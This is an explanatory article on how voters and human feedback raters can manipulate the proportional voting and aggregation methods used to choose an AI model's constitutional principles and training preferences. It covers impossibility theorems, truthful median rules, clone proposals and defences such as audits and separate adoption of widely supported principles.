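A group may gain by misreporting what it wants, even if every participant is genuine and every headcount is accurate. Proportional rules are vulnerable to this because they favour voters who seem to have got little so far.

In the vote on a ten-principle constitution, the method of equal shares gives each of the 100 voters a tenth of a slot to contribute. Suppose everyone supports an honesty principle, groups A, B and C also have lists of their own, and D and E share one principle that nobody else wants. If everyone votes sincerely, each voter contributes 0.01 of a slot to honesty. The ten voters in D and E then have 0.9 of a slot left, which is not enough for their shared principle. If all ten leave honesty off their ballots, the other 90 voters contribute about 0.011 each to include it. D and E then still have a full slot for their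 own principle, and they get honesty as well.

All ten have to hide their support. If nine do and one does not, that person loses 1/91 of a slot by being honest, and the group falls short by the same amount.

The gain also depends on how the developer uses leftover money. Honest voting leaves two slots empty here. If the developer fills them by raising everyone's budget, D and E get their principle anyway and gain nothing by lying. This step matters a lot in practice because equal shares spends only 45 percent of the money on average in real city votes before any such top-up, according to Papasotiropoulos and colleagues.

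Raising budgets does not always remove the incentive to hide support, though. In the earlier example with four principles that all 100 voters support, C loses its own principle even though the developer raises budgets. If just four of C's twelve voters hide their support for one of those shared principles, C regains its own principle and B loses one.

If every group reasoned this way about honesty, honesty would get no votes and be left out of the constitution, even though every group wanted it included. Hiding support also distorts the record. When D and E hide theirs, honesty appears to have 90 percent support and two groups opposed, so a developer might wrongly label it contested.

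A developer can test for this on pilot ballots by removing a group's approvals of a winning principle, recounting, and checking whether the group prefers the new result, judged by its original ballots. With five groups and ten winning principles, trying every combination of groups and principles takes at most 31,713 recounts, which a computer can easily do. The test covers only groups that act as blocs.

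### Peters's impossibility theorem

No proportional rule can avoid the problem entirely. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, considers rules that use approval ballots to choose a fixed number of winners. The theorem applies when there are at least three slots, more proposals than slots, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of slots, such as 100 voters and ten slots. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

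1. **Proportionality.** Suppose the voters divide into blocs that have no approvals in common. If a bloc large enough for one slot approves a single principle, that principle wins.
2. **Strategyproofness.** Voters cannot leave approved principles off their ballots and thereby get everything they would have got honestly, plus another principle they like.
3. **Weak efficiency.** A principle that nobody approves never takes a slot while enough others have support.

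These requirements are very mild. The first doesn't cover groups that deserve two slots, or voters whose approvals overlap. Peters added the third in 2020 to repair a gap in the original proof.

The core of the proof has three voters choosing three of four principles.

| Step | First voter approves | Second voter approves | Third voter approves | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frankness, kindness | Privacy | Brevity | Frankness, privacy, brevity |
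| 2 | Frankness, kindness | Frankness, privacy | Brevity | Frankness, privacy, brevity |
| 3 | Kindness | Frankness, privacy | Brevity | Kindness, privacy, brevity |

In step 1, privacy and brevity must win slots because each has a voter who wants nothing else. The remaining slot goes to frankness or kindness. Suppose it goes to frankness.

In step 2, the second voter approves frankness too. The winners have to stay the same, because otherwise this voter could leave frankness off their ballot, return to step 1 and get both principles they like.

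In step 3, the first voter approves only kindness, so kindness and brevity must win. The last slot must go to privacy, because if it went to frankness, the first voter in step 2 could drop frankness from the ballot and get both frankness and kindness instead of frankness alone.

Peters repeats these two moves until the ballots have almost returned to step 1. By then the third voter approves frankness and brevity but gets only frankness. If that voter dropped frankness from the ballot, the ballots would return to step 1, where both win, so the rule fails. To find the argument, Peters had a computer search for a rule that met the conditions. The search failed, and Peters extracted a short proof from the failure, then extended it by hand to larger votes.

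For some small electorates whose size is not a multiple of the number of slots, the search found rules that work. But if a bloc of just over an eleventh of the voters is enough to earn one of ten slots, the impossibility holds for any electorate of 100 or more, so a developer with 100 voters can't avoid it by recruiting one more.

Simply counting approvals is strategyproof, but it would give all ten slots to A. Voting for whole lists of principles doesn't help either. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for elections in which people approve parties and a party can win several seats. Most common rules can even be manipulated by voters who approve none of the winning parties.

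### Lotteries and medians

One way to remove the incentive to hide preferences is to draw a voter at random and let that person choose the whole list. The person drawn has no reason to lie, and nobody else's ballot matters. A's voters would choose the list 53 percent of the time and E's 3 percent, so the method is proportional on average, but whoever wins the draw fills all ten slots. Drawing ten people to choose one principle each would give a more balanced list, but people would again have a reason to hide what they want, because someone who expects another person to choose honesty will use their own choice on something else.

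Another way to avoid this problem is to divide something continuous, such as the share of training examples devoted to each topic. Suppose three voters want medical topics to get 20, 50 and 60 percent of the examples, and legal topics to get the rest. The average for medicine is 43 percent. If the third voter asks for 100 percent, the average rises to 57 percent, much closer to the 60 percent that voter wants.

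*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) uses medians instead. With three voters and two topics, its method adds four fixed votes at 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent to the voters' own three, then takes the middle of the seven numbers. The result can be 50 percent whether the third voter asks for 60 or 100.

The fixed votes also make the result proportional. If 53 of 100 voters want everything to go to one topic, it gets 53 percent, whereas an ordinary median would give it everything. With three or more topics, separate medians may not add up to 100 percent, so the method raises the added votes from zero until they do. Freeman and colleagues prove that there is still no way for voters to gain by lying if they want the smallest total difference, across all topics, between the final division and their own.

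A truthful method may choose one division even when another would suit some voters better and none worse. Freeman and colleagues show that only one method in their family avoids this, and it follows majorities too closely. If 100 voters want everything spent on one topic and 99 want everything spent on another, the 99 get nothing. Better compromises may exist, since *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) constructs a truthful method outside the family.

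Dividing a continuous budget doesn't solve the problem if voters only mark which topics they approve. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, cite a proof that no strategyproof rule for such ballots can both avoid waste and guarantee every voter something. They therefore look for rules under which voters gain little by lying. The Nash rule measures a voter's satisfaction as the share of the budget spent on topics they approve, and chooses the division with the highest product of all voters' satisfaction. Under this rule, no voter can more than double their satisfaction by lying.

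### How often lying pays

Aziz and colleagues also simulated votes with 100 voters and ten options. Across the four rules they tested, in 70 to 100 percent of cases at least one voter could gain by lying. Under the Nash rule somebody could always gain, but the largest gain available to any voter averaged only 11 to 18 percent, depending on how the simulation generated ballots. Under a rule that protects the worst-off voter, the largest gain averaged over 70 percent. In one case, a voter could multiply their satisfaction by 37 under a third rule, which spends each voter's share on the most popular option they approve.

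These figures assume that the voter knows everyone else's ballot and finds the best possible lie. They are high partly because almost any ballot shifts a continuous division slightly. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) notes that in ordinary elections with ranked ballots and one winner, the share of cases where a lone voter can gain by lying approaches zero as the electorate grows. A list of ten principles probably falls between these two cases, since one ballot rarely changes the list but a bloc's ballots can.

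Rules that favour small groups seem especially vulnerable to voters who hide what they want. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* reports measurements of how often some voter could gain this way under various rules for choosing several winners. The rate was highest for rules based on degressive proportionality, which favour small groups.

Hiding support can also backfire. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies groups that settle a series of questions, as a developer might settle a specification clause by clause. It considers two broad families of rules, most of which give extra weight to voters who have won less. Voters can exploit every rule in both families, except the one that counts approvals separately on each question, by opposing a popular option that will win anyway.

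Under rules that settle questions one at a time, a voter who misreports their preferences to gain influence over later decisions can end up less satisfied, because the extra influence changes those decisions in ways that are hard to foresee. Working out whether lying would help requires knowing everyone's votes on every question, and even then the problem is computationally hard in general. In simulations, voters gained more often than they lost, but the risk of loss was significant.

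People may be honest even when they could gain by lying. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) describes an experiment with two median-based rules. Under the rule that rewarded lying, people often voted sincerely, but under the other they mostly voted for extremes. A developer would therefore learn more from a pilot than from a theorem about what participants could do.

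### Copied proposals and control of the ballot

Under equal shares, copies of a popular principle can displace other principles. Suppose everyone supports honesty, each of the five groups also has its own list, and the developer raises budgets to fill all ten slots. The constitution then contains honesty, six principles from group A's list, two from B's and one from C's. If someone submits honesty in three more wordings and everyone approves those too, all four versions win. A loses two principles and C loses its only one. Honesty may also get four times the weight in training.

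*COWPEA (Candidates Optimally Weighted in Proportional Election using Approval voting)* (2023) proposes that copying a candidate should neither help nor harm a faction, unless the faction has too few candidates to fill its proportional share. B, for example, is due two principles, so if only one of its proposals reached the ballot, a copy of that proposal would let B fill the rest of its share.

Some rules for ranked ballots, including instant-runoff voting, are immune to exact copies, but *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) notes that most well-studied ones are not. Under the usual definition for approval ballots, given in *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024), two candidates are clones if exactly the same voters approve both. By that definition, every principle on A's list is a clone of every other, even if one concerns privacy and another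 medical advice. Software that merged proposals by their supporters would reduce A's list to a single principle, so someone has to read the text to tell which proposals are copies.

Near-copies also let groups hide support in a way that looks legitimate. D and E could propose "tell the truth", approve only that wording, and leave the other groups to pay for "be honest".

Whoever controls the ballot may have more power than any voter. If a moderator rejects the principle that D and E share, their ten voters are entitled to a full slot but have no proposal to use it on. The guarantee to cohesive groups doesn't protect them, because it covers only proposals on the ballot. In Collective Constitutional AI, staff wrote the first statements and decided which of the public's statements to remove. They may have done this fairly, but a proportional count afterwards could not have corrected a biased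 selection.

Proposers can also adjust what they submit. *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) uses votes from Warsaw to simulate proposers who repeatedly change their projects' prices. After 10,000 rounds, most projects won or lost by far smaller margins than at the start. In a constitution with a word limit, proposers of a popular principle could similarly add clauses until it only just fitted.

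### Raters who exaggerate

Raters can influence a model by exaggerating how much they care. Suppose one rater cares only about frankness and another only about brevity. The first of two answers scores 0.5 on each quality, while the second scores 0.75 on frankness and 0 on brevity. If both raters report honestly, the first answer wins with a total satisfaction of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater claims to care three times as much as they do, the second answer wins by 2.25 to 2. This raises the first rater's true satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to 0.

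Raters only compare answers, but they can still exaggerate how strongly they prefer one, because under the standard model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. A rater who would honestly choose the franker answer 73 percent of the time can appear to prefer it three times as strongly by choosing it 95 percent of the time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also prove that with *k* raters, any method that rules out manipulation entirely (a strategyproof method) can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the possible total satisfaction, or a fifth with five raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or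 choose between two fixed answers. Following one rater serves the group very badly if all the others want the opposite.

Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each feature of the answers. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. With *d* features, the loss in quality compared with the best possible model is at most roughly proportional to

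√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

The method also assumes that the model can change each feature independently, which is doubtful for qualities such as length and thoroughness. It requires each rater's comparisons to cover the full range of behaviour that any rater's lies could produce. Medians favour majorities, so if the raters mirror the population and everyone in A agrees on a feature, A's view is the median and the other four groups have no influence on it.

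Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They show that a developer can prevent exaggeration by counting only which answer each person prefers on each question, not how strongly. One such method answers each question as a randomly drawn person would, and the developer can draw people from the five groups in proportion to population. A single model can reproduce the method's average effect. People then do best by telling the truth, even if they don't know the weights, as long as their answers cannot change the weights.

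The method can do very badly when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, in theory, the resulting loss in total satisfaction has no limit. They then tested the method on real choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers, using data from 2,387 raters for the chatbot answers. It lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total satisfaction, because the real disagreements did not follow this pattern.

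They also find that ordinary training from human feedback is close to strategyproof if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble those users ask. This makes sense because a rater who is already fully consistent cannot exaggerate by making their preference look any stronger. But the result assumes that the model gives each answer about as often as the data imply, which is not true when training turns a 60–40 split among raters into a 98–2 split in the model's answers.

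A developer could pay raters in a way that rewards honesty instead of changing how it combines their judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that can elicit truthful opinions even when there is no correct answer to check them against. These schemes would make each comparison more expensive, and they may not deter a rater from lying if that rater cares more about the model's politics than about the money.

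### Defences and their price

Concealing the votes until the count is over makes it harder for groups to tell which principles will win without their support. It also stops group leaders from checking whether members followed instructions, which matters when a single member who votes honestly can spoil the plan. But people hardly need a running total to guess that a principle like honesty will win, and concealment removes the live feedback that helps participants find common ground. The developer should still publish anonymous ballots afterwards so that outsiders can check the count.

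A developer could run random audits by interviewing some voters again or repeating comparisons with some raters. The audits may reveal that a whole group rejected a principle its members defend in conversation. They can't prove that anyone lied, because people change their minds and some sincerely hold extreme views. If the developer discarded the most consistent raters, it would remove people who sincerely care a great deal along with those who exaggerate.

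Removing duplicates protects the other proposals but gives more power to whoever decides what counts as a duplicate. For example, merging "the model may criticise religious leaders" with "the model may criticise public figures" could erase the dispute that the vote is meant to settle. The developer can limit this power by publishing every merger before the vote and letting the proposers object.

Drawing the voters at random makes it harder for a group to organise, especially if they vote soon after learning that they have been chosen. It also makes representation less reliable. A simple draw of 100 people has about a 5 percent chance of including nobody from group E. Quotas for each group would fix this.

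For principles that nearly everyone supports, the most direct defence is to adopt them separately, for example at 85 percent approval, without deducting anything from voters' shares of the slots. D and E can then support honesty without using any of their shares. If honesty does not count towards the ten slots, they also have enough for their shared principle, and the constitution may grow to 11. If the total has to stay at ten, each voter has only 0.09 of a slot left for the rest, and D and E again have too little for their shared principle, but hiding their support for honesty no longer helps them.
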